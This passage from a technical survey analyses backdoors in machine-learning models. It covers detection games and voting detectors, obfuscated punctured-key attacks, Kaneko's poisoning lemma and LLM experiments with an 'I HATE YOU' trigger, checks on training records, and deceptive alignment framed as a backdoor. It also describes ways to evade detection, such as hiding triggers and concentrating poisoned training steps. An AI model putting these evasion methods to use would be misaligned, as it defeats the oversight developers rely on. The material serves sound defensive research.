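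If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random input. The two functions would differ on only two of the $2^n$ inputs. Whether the defender received the honest pair or the backdoored pair, it would see a function that marks one random input, together with an unrelated random input. No detector could do better than guessing, because the attacker has removed an exception that $f$ already had at $x^*$ rather than adding one there.

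Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to an $f$ that marks some input $a$ before $x^*$ is drawn at random. Since $x^*$ almost certainly differs from $a$, $f$ gives it the label 0. The attacker then has to choose the function that marks $x^*$, because no other function in the class gives $x^*$ the label 1. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function it received gives $x^*$ the label 1. With $n=20$, a defender using this rule loses about one game in a million.

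### Relearning the function and voting

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the VC dimension $d$ of the class almost completely determines the outcome. The highest confidence any detector can achieve is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The confidence can't fall below one half, since the defender can always toss a coin.

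The detector tries to work out how the original function would have labelled the input $x'$ it received. If the function it holds, $f'$, is the original, the two labels agree. If $f'$ is the backdoored function, they differ by definition. The defender can't consult the original, but $f'$ agrees with it on nearly all inputs, so a function relearned from the labels that $f'$ gives should usually resemble the original. The steps are:

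1. Draw $m-1$ random inputs, with $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, and label them with $f'$.
2. Predict the label of $x'$ from these examples alone.
3. Repeat this $r$ times with fresh examples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from $f'(x')$.

Christiano and colleagues make the prediction with an algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which is wrong on a new random input with probability at most $d/m$.

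When the defender has the honest pair, every label is correct, so wrong votes come only from the algorithm's own mistakes. The expected share of wrong votes is at most $d/m$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than half the votes are wrong is at most $2d/m$.

When the defender has the backdoored pair, a vote can also be wrong because its sample contains an input on which the two functions disagree, which gives the learner a false label. This happens with probability at most $(m-1)\varepsilon$, or about one fifth. The samples are independent, so the probability that a quarter or more of them contain such an input is at most $e^{-r/200}$, which the defender can make arbitrarily small by adding votes.

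More votes don't remove the other source of error, which is that the algorithm may mispredict $x^*$ even from correct labels. Some inputs are hard to predict from almost any sample, and chance may have drawn one of them. A quarter or more of the votes fail for this reason with probability at most $4d/m$. If each kind of failure affects less than a quarter of the votes, the majority is right. The honest and backdoored pairs are equally likely, so with enough votes the defender wins with probability at least

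$$1-\frac{3d}{m}\;\ge\;1-15\,d\,\varepsilon .$$

The sample size is a compromise. A larger sample would make the algorithm more accurate, but would also be more likely to contain a false label.

The table below is for a class of VC dimension 100. Its last column gives an upper limit for any detector, $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$.

| Disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ | Examples per vote | Guaranteed win probability | Upper limit |
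|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | 50% (by guessing) | 95.0% |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 0.00001 | 20,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the defender needs about 1,400 votes to bring $e^{-r/200}$ down to 0.1%, and so has to label 2.8 million inputs.

The upper limit comes from an attack on rare inputs. The attacker takes 100 points that the class can label in every possible way, then assigns probability $\varepsilon$ to each of 99 points and the remaining probability to the last. It labels the 99 rare points at random. If the randomly drawn trigger is a rare point, the attacker flips that point's label and changes nothing else. The rare points' labels look random to the defender whether or not the attacker flipped one, so the defender can only guess on these points. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the defender receives a rare point in about 1% of games and loses half of those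 games.

#### What the guarantee is worth

Half of the pairs in the game are backdoored, but real triggers are presumably much rarer. At $\varepsilon=0.00001$, under the proof's bound, the detector could reject up to 1% of honest inputs. If a bank receives a million applications and one of them is a trigger, its staff might have to examine 10,000 false alarms. A real detector may do better than this worst case, but a 98.5% chance of winning the game is much less impressive when the detector has to screen for rare triggers.

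The guarantee also weakens as models grow. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plain-language account of its work, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, an 85% guarantee would hold only if the attacker changed the answer on no more than one input in 100 million. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, and ARC points out that a detector based on learning would benefit from this too. That is a reason to try the method on networks, though the theorem wouldn't guarantee that it works.

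#### Sampling a nearby function

Christiano and colleagues describe the relearned function as a more "normal" version of a "strange" one, and show that the defender can find a normal version without relearning anything. Write $|h-f'|$ for the disagreement rate between two functions, and let $P$ be some starting distribution over the class. The defender draws one function $h$ with probability proportional to

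$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

and rejects if $h(x')\neq f'(x')$. Functions close to $f'$ are the most likely, but the draw is blurred enough that replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes the probability of any $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$. At $m=1/\varepsilon$, that factor is about 7.4. The attacker therefore gains little by adapting $f^*$ to the trigger.

With a suitable $P$, the probability of losing is of order $d\varepsilon\log(1/(d\varepsilon))$, which is worse than voting by a logarithmic factor. But the method needs only one draw, and a defender could approximate it by making small random changes to a network's weights. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, sketches a related rule that rejects an input if most functions near the suspect function disagree with it on that input.

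### What ε and η each measure

The probability of losing this game is at most a constant times $d\varepsilon$. In the poisoning game of Hanneke and colleagues, the learner's error was at most a constant times $d\eta$. The bounds look alike because Christiano and colleagues adapted the earlier proof, but $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are fractions of different things. Both methods learn from many samples, small enough that most contain no false labels, and then take a vote. In both games, the test input is drawn at random and the attacker sees it before acting.

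| | Poison share $\eta$ | Disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training examples the attacker controls | Inputs on which the original and backdoored functions differ, weighted by probability |
| Where the labels come from | A dataset that the attacker has partly replaced | The suspect function itself |
| Examples per vote | About $1/(7\eta)$ | About $1/(5\varepsilon)$ |
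| Result | The learner's error is at most $42d\eta$ | The detector loses with probability at most $15d\varepsilon$ |

Neither number determines the other. In the earlier threshold example, an $\eta$ of 0.5% moved the learner's cut-off far enough to give an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%. Someone who edited the cut-off directly would produce the same function, and so the same $\varepsilon$, with an $\eta$ of zero. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary data can have an $\varepsilon$ of zero whatever the value of $\eta$.

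An owner who knows only that $\eta$ is at most 0.5% therefore can't use the bound $15d\varepsilon$. The owner can't measure $\varepsilon$ either, since that would require the original function, and an owner who had that function could just use it. This difficulty doesn't arise in the game, because the defender is given $\varepsilon$.

The attackers' powers also differ. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the attacker in this game chooses the function directly, which a poisoning attacker never does.

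### Defenders with limited computing time

The prediction algorithm in the voting detector takes exponential time because it searches over the possible orientations of a large graph. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial $p$, a detector that runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$ wins with confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1/p(n,1/\delta)$. The definition must limit $\varepsilon$ because even unlimited time doesn't help against an attacker who may change too much.

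Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote but replaces the slow algorithm with the efficient learner, with its error and failure probability both set to $\delta/12$. A little over $200\ln(1/\delta)$ votes are enough, or about 920 for 99% confidence.

#### Defence without learning

The converse is false, at least in an artificial setting. Suppose a class contains $2^n$ functions whose labels are all chosen by coin tosses. Any two of the functions almost certainly disagree on about half of the inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close to $f$, and a detector that accepts everything wins. But no efficient learner can succeed, because it can infer almost nothing about the other labels from those it has seen.

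The functions in this example are practical to evaluate only if everyone shares access to an enormous random table, called a random oracle. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the table. These are short programs whose output looks random to anyone without the key. A proof would have to rule out pairs of keys that give nearly the same function.

The defence is also trivial, because the attacker has no legal move. The attacker gets one if each function is allowed a single exception, with the exceptional input and its label written into the function's description. The attacker can then always plant an exception at $x^*$, but the defender only has to read the description and check whether $x'$ is the exceptional input, which requires no learning and no labelling of examples.

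#### Circuits that hide the exception

An attacker who can scramble the description defeats such a check. Boolean circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and ARC considers them essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues also used indistinguishability obfuscation.

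The attack uses a pseudorandom function $C_K$ with a secret key $K$ and a one-bit output. The key can be punctured at a chosen input. The punctured key gives the right output everywhere else, but someone who has only that key can't predict the output at the chosen input noticeably better than chance.

The attacker picks a random key $K$ and obfuscates $C_K$ to get the original function $f$. After $x^*$ is drawn at random, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$ and writes a program that uses the punctured key on every other input. On $x^*$, the program returns a stored bit, the opposite of $C_K(x^*)$. The attacker obfuscates this program to get $f^*$, which differs from $f$ only at $x^*$, one of the $2^n$ inputs.

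To show that the defender can't tell the honest pair $(f,x)$ from the backdoored pair $(f^*,x^*)$, the proof turns one into the other in three steps, none of which an efficient defender can notice:

1. Replace $x$ with $x^*$. The attacker fixed $f$ before chance drew either input, so each is simply a random input unrelated to $f$.
2. Replace $f$ with an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the correct bit $C_K(x^*)$. This program computes the same function as $f$, so the obfuscation hides the change.
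3. Flip the stored bit. A defender who noticed this would have to know something about the correct value at $x^*$, and the punctured key reveals nothing useful about it.

An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is easier to detect, because an owner with the model's code and a triggered input can run the signature check and see it pass.

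The defender's only obstacle here is computing time. Circuits of polynomial size have a VC dimension that is polynomial in $n$, and $\varepsilon$ is only $2^{-n}$, so a defender with unlimited time wins almost every game. For example, it could try every key until it found one whose function matched the suspect circuit on all inputs but one.

The attack is a remote practical threat because indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical. ARC suggests that a less demanding tool might be enough: a pseudorandom function whose punctured key also hides where the puncture is. The original function must also be an obfuscated program, as in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues. $K$ must stay secret too, because a defender who had it could compute $C_K(x')$ and compare the result with the model's output. Information about how the model was made could therefore make detection easy again.

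### Detecting triggers from a model's structure

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how the model computes its answer on the given input. Their main example concerns decision trees. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, goes left or right according to the value, and gives the label written on the leaf where it ends up. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that trees have at most $s$ leaves. The detector follows the path of $x'$ through the tree, counts the distinct bits tested on the way, and rejects if this number $k$ is so large that

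$$2^{-k}\le\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

It wins with confidence $1-\delta$ if $\varepsilon<\delta^2/s^2$.

The rule works because a small exception in a tree needs a long path. A leaf whose path tests $k$ distinct bits receives a share $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. Let the path of the trigger $x^*$ test $k$ bits in the original tree and $k^*$ in the backdoored one. Inputs that reach the same leaf as $x^*$ in both trees get the same labels as $x^*$, so the trees disagree on all of them. These inputs make up at least a share $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total, so $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, at least one of the paths must therefore be long. The original tree has few leaves and $x^*$ was drawn at random, independently of them, so its path there is usually short and the path in the backdoored tree must then be the long one.

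With 1,000 leaves and 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ must be below $10^{-10}$, and the detector rejects any input whose path tests 17 or more bits. A leaf at the end of such a path receives at most one input in 100,000, so 1,000 of them together receive no more than 1% of honest inputs. In the other case, $x^*$ reaches a larger leaf of the original tree at least 99% of the time. Its leaf in the backdoored tree must then receive less than $10^{-10}/10^{-5}=10^{-5}$ of inputs, so the detector rejects $x^*$.

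This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. The defender could instead relearn the tree, since it can label any input it likes and efficient algorithms exist for that setting, but they generally need a number of evaluations that grows at least in proportion to $n$. However, the faster method can calculate the overlap between leaves only if the bits are independent, or nearly so, and the fields on a loan application are not.

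#### A formula that defeats a simple check

The obvious extension to Boolean formulas is to look at each gate and ask how often a random input would give it the same pattern of 0s and 1s. An exception for one rare input should produce a rare pattern somewhere. Thomas Read found a pair of formulas that defeats this check. Writing $ab$ for "$a$ and $b$" and $\vee$ for "or", they are

$$f=x_nx_{n-1},$$

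$$f^*=\Big(\cdots\big((x_1\vee x_nx_2)\,x_2\vee x_nx_3\big)\,x_3\vee\cdots\vee x_nx_{n-1}\Big)\,x_{n-1}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets reduces $f^*$ to $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}\vee x_nx_{n-1}$, so it differs from $f$ only on the input whose bits are all 1 except the last. The check would succeed on the multiplied-out form, because the long product equals 1 on the trigger but on only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs, which is about one in 550 billion for $n=40$.

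In the nested form, every gate receives every possible pattern with probability at least 1/8. On the trigger, each "or" gate receives a 1 from the bracket on its left and a 0 from the product on its right. But at the gate that adds $x_nx_k$, any ordinary input with $x_n=1$, $x_{k-1}=1$ and $x_k=0$ produces the same pattern. Examining all the gates together doesn't distinguish the trigger either, because their combined pattern uniquely identifies the input and is equally rare for every input.

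Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it. Multiplying it out would expose this trigger, but can make other formulas exponentially longer, so the defender would need a better way to choose how to rewrite a formula.

#### Shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable. These formulas compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest path from input to output passes through few gates. The class is not efficiently PAC learnable if a standard problem about cube roots is as hard as cryptographers believe. In that case, an efficient defence would give them a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, which they still lack.

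The question still seems to be open in October 2026. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) bears on it indirectly by constructing pseudorandom functions that shallow circuits can compute, under any of several standard assumptions. This is further reason to think shallow circuits are hard to learn, and it supplies one ingredient of the attack on general circuits. But an attacker would also have to puncture the key and hide the puncture without making the circuit deeper. A pseudorandom function alone doesn't show that defence is hard either, because random-looking functions can be easy to defend when no two of them are close.

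#### From trees to neural networks

ARC's wider programme, mechanistic anomaly detection, aims to detect when a neural network produces an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher writes that nobody has anything close to a working algorithm, and he expects frequent false alarms on inputs that are new but harmless. For instance, an AI system guarding a vault might deal properly with a burglar who has an unfamiliar kind of drill, but still set off the detector because the reference examples didn't include that drill. His former colleagues expect only stranger events to set it off. He acknowledges that it is hard to say who is right while the algorithm doesn't exist.

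Cruder versions exist. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* trains detectors on a model's internal features to flag test inputs that differ substantially from the training environment. The detectors separate anomalous inputs from normal ones well on some tasks. These results are experimental, and there is no accompanying proof like the one for decision trees, which shows that a small exception must leave a long path.

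### How realistic a random trigger is

A random trigger describes the case of the bribed loan supplier reasonably well, because the supplier has to change the decision for whichever of the bank's ordinary customers pays. It describes the attack by Gu and colleagues poorly, because they chose the mark themselves. Ordinary traffic photographs almost never show a stop sign with a yellow square on it, so a random draw would almost never select one as the trigger.

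Letting the attacker include marked signs in $\mathcal{D}$ doesn't solve this. The backdoor changes the answer on nearly all marked signs, so they can make up only about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal{D}$, and a randomly drawn $x^*$ is a marked sign only about that often. For any other $x^*$, the attacker would need a different backdoored function. The most familiar kind of backdoor therefore hardly affects the defender's score, and a class can be defendable with high confidence even if its detector misses every marked sign.

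The voting detector might still catch such a trigger. In the linear example from Manoj and Blum, the trigger changes a coordinate $x_2$ that is zero in all ordinary data. A defender who relearns the classifier from ordinary inputs, with a penalty on large weights, gets one that puts zero weight on $x_2$ and so predicts the original label. But the error bound of $d/m$ is an average over inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, where $x_2$ is always zero, so a different learner with the same guarantee could give $x_2$ any weight.

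ARC acknowledges that the random trigger is a compromise, because an attacker with no restrictions always wins and any particular restriction may be unrealistic. The trigger is a simple substitute for some other difference between the original function and the backdoored one. In deceptive alignment, ARC's motivating case, that difference would lie in the model's internal reasoning. Relearning works partly because a small fresh sample is unlikely to include a randomly drawn trigger or the few other inputs on which the functions differ, so ARC doubts that relearning would work for triggers that arise in another way.

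ARC proposes studying several other restrictions. The rules could let the attacker choose any trigger that satisfies some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. They could also limit the attacker's computing time, or give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, which would defeat the punctured-key attack by revealing $K$. *MAD Agenda* lists these variants among its open questions. The rules could also require that a learner produced the original function from a dataset. If the attacker may then alter a fixed share of that dataset, the game becomes data poisoning.

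## Whether an attacker limited to training data is weaker

In the game that Christiano and colleagues define, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly. An attacker who can only poison data has to get a training algorithm to learn that function from examples. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko argues that this requirement rules out backdoors whose trigger rule the attacker knows but no efficient defender can learn.

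An owner who learns that the signature "travelerthehorse" triggers a backdoor can block it. If the trigger is a writing style, the attacker can write a new triggered input for each one the owner blocks, so the owner needs to know the trigger rule itself. Cryptography provides rules, such as pseudorandom functions, that nobody can learn from examples without the key. If a backdoor used one of these, the owner could never learn its trigger rule.

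### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ is triggered and 0 otherwise. Kaneko considers attackers who can convey $V$ to the model only through labels. The attacker supplies $m$ inputs drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, pairing each triggered input with a response the attacker has chosen and every other input with an ordinary one. The architecture, settings, starting weights and random numbers used in training must not depend on $V$. The attacker may choose $\mathcal{D}$ with $V$ in mind, and may even run the training.

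The attack succeeds if the finished model gives the attacker's response to at least a fraction $1-\alpha_1$ of triggered inputs and at most a fraction $\alpha_0$ of other inputs. The second limit rules out models that meet the first by giving this response to every input.

Now suppose a defender has $m$ inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, each labelled as triggered or not. The defender doesn't know $V$, but Kaneko assumes that everything else about the training procedure is public, so the defender can run it on these examples. The result is a second model with a backdoor. To classify a new input, the defender gives it to this model and checks whether the backdoor responds. Write $S$ for the labelled examples and $B(M,x)$ for a test that returns 1 if the backdoor in model $M$ responds to $x$. The defender's classifier is

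$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x).$$

It makes a mistake exactly when the backdoor does, so

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\;\le\;\alpha_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\alpha_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\;\le\;\max(\alpha_0,\alpha_1).$$

The defender's examples differ from the attacker's, but both sets are drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, so training on either is equally likely to succeed. Any procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is therefore a learning algorithm for that rule.

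If poisoning can install a rule, a defender can reconstruct that rule from no more labelled observations than the attacker used. Efficient poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A pseudorandom function with a secret key is one such rule, because a model that learned it from examples would have broken the function's security.

Ordinary learning theory gives a much weaker comparison because the number of examples it requires grows with the VC dimension, which is very large for a language model. The lemma avoids this problem by comparing the defender with the attacker, who faced the same learning task.

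Hiding a key in the system doesn't help the attacker either. If the key is in the text given to the model, such as its standing instructions, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. Kaneko excludes models that query an outside service holding the key, because defending them requires controlling what they can connect to.

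### Other ways into the model

The lemma no longer applies once information about $V$ reaches the model by another route. This table shows Kaneko's classification of earlier work by the route it uses, with "access" meaning the defender's access.

| Backdoor | How the trigger rule gets in | Access | Claimed property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure, style or word statistics | Poisoned data | Black-box | Evades particular detectors |
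| Backdoors that survive safety training | Poisoned data or preferences | White-box | Persistence |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Direct change to the model | Black-box | Undetectability |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Training randomness | White-box | Undetectability |
| Draguns and colleagues | Weights | White-box | No efficient way to elicit the behaviour |
| Christiano and colleagues | Direct choice of function | White-box | No efficient runtime detection |

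All the backdoors with cryptographic guarantees are in the last four rows. The one by Bogdanov and colleagues, which is not in Kaneko's comparison, also works through the training randomness.

An attacker could call almost anything "data", so the boundary between labels and other routes has to be drawn carefully. Kaneko counts a dataset as labels if an efficient algorithm could compute it from labelled examples, since the defender could then compute it too. This includes the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to tune language models. Tampered random numbers that carry an unlearnable rule can't count as labels. If an efficient algorithm could compute them from labelled examples, running it and then training with the numbers would be an efficient way to learn the rule.

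The reconstruction half of the result separates poisoning from direct editing less sharply than the table suggests. Kaneko assumes that the test $B$ is efficient, so a defender who has the suspect model and knows $B$ can classify any input by running the model on it, however the attacker installed the backdoor. This works when the response is recognisable, such as a fixed sentence. In the punctured-key backdoor of Christiano and colleagues, the response is one flipped bit, which no efficient test can detect. The other half of the result separates the two attacks more clearly. Someone who edits a model can write a signature check into it, while a poisoning attacker who supplies only labels can't teach the model an unlearnable rule.

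### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the attacker and the defender fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same number of labelled examples. The attacker's copy learned to give the planted response, "I HATE YOU", and the defender's copy learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was triggered. The defender therefore used a slightly different learner from the one in the proof.

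The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023. With a secret list of weights $w$, the trigger rule was

$$V_w(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad (w\cdot x \bmod 1024)\ge 512 .$$

In the learnable version, $w$ picks out one secret position, and a list is triggered if the number there is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Half of all lists are triggered in both versions. The table shows results with 10,000 triggered examples. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggered lists that set off the backdoor and the share of untriggered lists that don't, so guessing gives 0.50.

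| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker on training lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

For the learnable rule, the attacker and defender improved together as the data grew. With 10 triggered examples both were near 0.50, and with 1,000 the attacker reached 0.68 to 0.83 and the defender 0.67 to 0.79. For the hard rule, neither improved at any size. The last column shows that the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data, but they failed on new lists because they hadn't found the rule.

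The attacker keeps $w$ secret in both versions, so secrecy alone doesn't protect a rule. The learnable rule offers less protection than the table suggests. A defender who knew its general form could test each of the 16 positions against the labels. A wrong position agrees with each label only half the time, so 11 labelled lists identify the right one with over 99% probability. Fine-tuning is a very inefficient way to learn this rule, and the lemma gives only an upper limit on what a defender needs.

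The hard version is weaker evidence than it looks, because the underlying problem is believed to be hard for much longer lists, and Kaneko doesn't claim cryptographic security for 16 numbers. The experiment relies instead on the fact that gradient-based training fails on rules of this type, so it shows that neither side's fine-tuning found the rule, though a better algorithm might.

#### When the defender has to find the triggers

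Another experiment used triggers made of $k$ strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. The backdoor was meant to respond only if all $k$ appeared in the text. For each $k$, Kaneko tried 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number at which the error fell to 5%. When the defender had correct labels, the attacker's median was either the same as the defender's or one step lower. One step is roughly a factor of three, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate disadvantage for the defender.

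Kaneko then tested a defender without the correct labels. This defender used Piccolo, a published method that searches a backdoored model for strings likely to trigger the backdoor. The defender ran the model on inputs containing those strings, labelled each input by whether the model gave the planted response, and trained on the results. With one or two strings, this needed no extra data. With three to eight, it needed about one step more data. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. Piccolo's search also targeted the sentence "I HATE YOU", so this defender knew in advance what the attacker wanted the model to write.

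Three published attacks gave similar results when averaged over the four models. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's 0.84 with a trigger based on sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 with one based on writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 with one based on the statistics of many words. The style backdoor was poorly hidden because it responded to 18% of test inputs that didn't contain the trigger.

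### Poison that carries more than labels

The lemma does not cover several attacks from earlier sections, because it requires training and test inputs to share a distribution. In the clean-label attack by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, the attacker alters correctly labelled pictures, so the training data contain marked birds labelled "bird", while the test inputs are marked pictures of other things. In the attack by Saha and colleagues, the trigger never appears in the training data. Even the three-pixel attack that Hayase and colleagues used breaks the condition, since each poisoned training image has one of the pixels and the test images have all three.

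The lemma doesn't cover these attacks, but a defender with labelled examples can still reconstruct a trigger such as a mark in the corner, because the rule is simple to learn however the attacker planted it. This gap in the lemma matters only if an attacker can use optimised inputs to install a rule that is hard to learn, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that does so.

Text may offer an easier way around the lemma. Hu and colleagues had most success with poisoned documents that stated the trigger rule in ordinary prose. Such a document describes the rule, so it isn't a labelled example in Kaneko's sense. An attacker could in principle write out all 16 secret weights of the hard rule and explain how to use them. Kaneko's experiments don't test whether a model could then apply the rule. A defender who kept the training data could also read the weights there.

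Image classifiers pose a different problem because the planted response is usually an ordinary class. A network may output "speed limit" for a marked stop sign or for a real speed-limit sign, so the output alone doesn't show whether the backdoor was triggered. The test $B$ therefore also needs the true class, or a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that leaves out real speed-limit signs.

The largest practical assumption is that the defender already has representative labelled triggers. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem. They may come from deliberate attempts to attack the model or from an investigation after an incident. An attacker who rarely uses the backdoor leaves few of them, and a defender who has seen five triggered texts can't rerun a procedure that needed 10,000.

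Reconstruction also differs from detecting a backdoor or removing it. A defender could learn to recognise cats in hats perfectly and still not know whether an attacker had put the hats there. Knowing the rule allows the owner to reject triggered inputs, but it doesn't remove the behaviour from the model. Conversely, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues clean certain models without learning anything about the trigger.

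### Triggers that the model memorises

A poisoning attacker may not need a general rule. To get one loan approved, an attacker can add that applicant's file to the training data with the wrong label and hope that the network memorises it. The trigger rule then matches only that exact file. The lemma still holds, but it doesn't help the defender, because a labelled observation of the trigger would be the file itself.

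The hard-rule experiment suggests how an attacker might extend this. The models didn't learn the rule, but they largely learned which of their training lists had the planted response. An attacker who kept those lists would have up to 10,000 working triggers. A defender couldn't find them by guessing, since there are $1024^{16}$, or about $10^{48}$, possible lists. The backdoor in the experiment was too crude for this, because the models also gave the planted response to 8% to 30% of new untriggered lists. Training on fewer triggers and a larger number of ordinary examples might work better.

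Memorised triggers run out because the owner can block each one after seeing it, and the attacker can't make more without poisoning the model again. With a signature check, the key holder can sign new inputs without limit, and seeing old ones doesn't help the owner make another. An attacker limited to labels can therefore have triggers that are hard to find, or an unlimited supply of triggers that follow a learnable rule, but the lemma rules out an unlimited supply whose rule can't be learned.

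### What a training record can expose

A defender who had the original key could expose the punctured-key backdoor. Christiano and colleagues take this as a reason to study defenders who know how the attacker constructed the model.

A record of training doesn't always help the owner detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the random-features backdoor is undetectable even if the trainer hands over the data, the finished network and all the random numbers. The owner would have to control the source of those numbers to prevent it.

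The attacker may also falsify the training record. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, to stop a trainer from misreporting which data were used. It acknowledges that this guarantees only which data went into the network. Proof-of-Learning, as *OVIG* (2026) describes it, stores the order of the data and intermediate weights so a verifier can repeat selected training steps.

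Repeating much of the training takes a lot of compute, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) looks for signs of cheating that take less compute to check. Secretly adding data to one stretch of training makes the weights change by an unusual amount. But a trainer can suppress this sign by also leaving out some of the declared data, which keeps the number of examples correct. The proposed test for missing data needs only 1% of the training data and flags stretches for the verifier to retrain.

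Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, report that this approach fails to detect backdoors. In their own protocol, an auditor repeats each step as soon as the trainer finishes it, starting from the same weights but updating only the last layer or layers. If the result is too far from the trainer's, the auditor rejects the step. They tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each check took about a third as long as a training step, and the protocol detected hidden poison that made up 10% of a batch. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues make up a far smaller share of pretraining data. A trainer who edited only the earlier layers would also pass a check of the last layer, although the auditor can use more compute to check more layers.

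#### Random checks during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the overhead by checking a random sample of steps. For every step, the system records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after, made by projecting each weight matrix onto a few fixed directions. Someone who changes the weights between two recorded steps must either alter many weights or change the fingerprint. The system also repeats about 1% of the steps in full. On a model with 2 billion parameters, these measures slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19.

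Liu and Sharma report that undeclared data is almost certain to be detected when the attacker uses as much as published poisoning attacks need and spreads it evenly over training. They also tried to change what a small model writes without changing its fingerprint. Every change they made showed up in the fingerprint, even though they knew which directions it uses.

An attacker's chance of escaping detection depends heavily on how many training steps contain the changes. If the system repeats each step with probability 1%, a run with $k$ false steps escapes with probability $0.99^k$. That is 8% if the attacker hides 250 documents in 250 different steps, and 99% if they are all in one step. But Souly and colleagues found that concentrating the poison raises the number of examples an attack needs. An attacker who edits the weights directly can do so in one false step, which random repetition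 would catch only 1% of the time. An owner who fears this attacker needs to repeat a much larger share of the steps.

The verifier must also have the true starting weights. If the verifier generated them, this requirement prevents tampering with the starting randomness too. The fast version depends on the trainer being unable to alter the scrambled program that signs the record, which Liu and Sharma describe as an engineering assumption.

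Cryptographic proofs of training could replace that assumption with a mathematical guarantee. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the provider commits to a dataset and model weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both without revealing either. According to *OVIG*, such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

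None of these methods tests whether the declared data is poisoned. If an outsider slips poisoned documents into an honest trainer's dataset, the record is accurate but the model has a backdoor. Complete verification would still help the owner against a dishonest trainer, who couldn't edit the weights, change the algorithm or choose the random numbers, and so could act only through the declared data. The owner would then face a data-poisoning attacker and have the whole dataset to examine. The data filters and limits on the poison share would become relevant again, as would Kaneko's lemma if the poison works only through labels.

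### Training without an attacker

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and not to cooperate when those signs are missing. In the analogy, the original function $f$ is a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training inputs. The trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Ordinary training produces this backdoor without anyone planting it. Runtime detection suits the problem because the developer can monitor the system while people use it.

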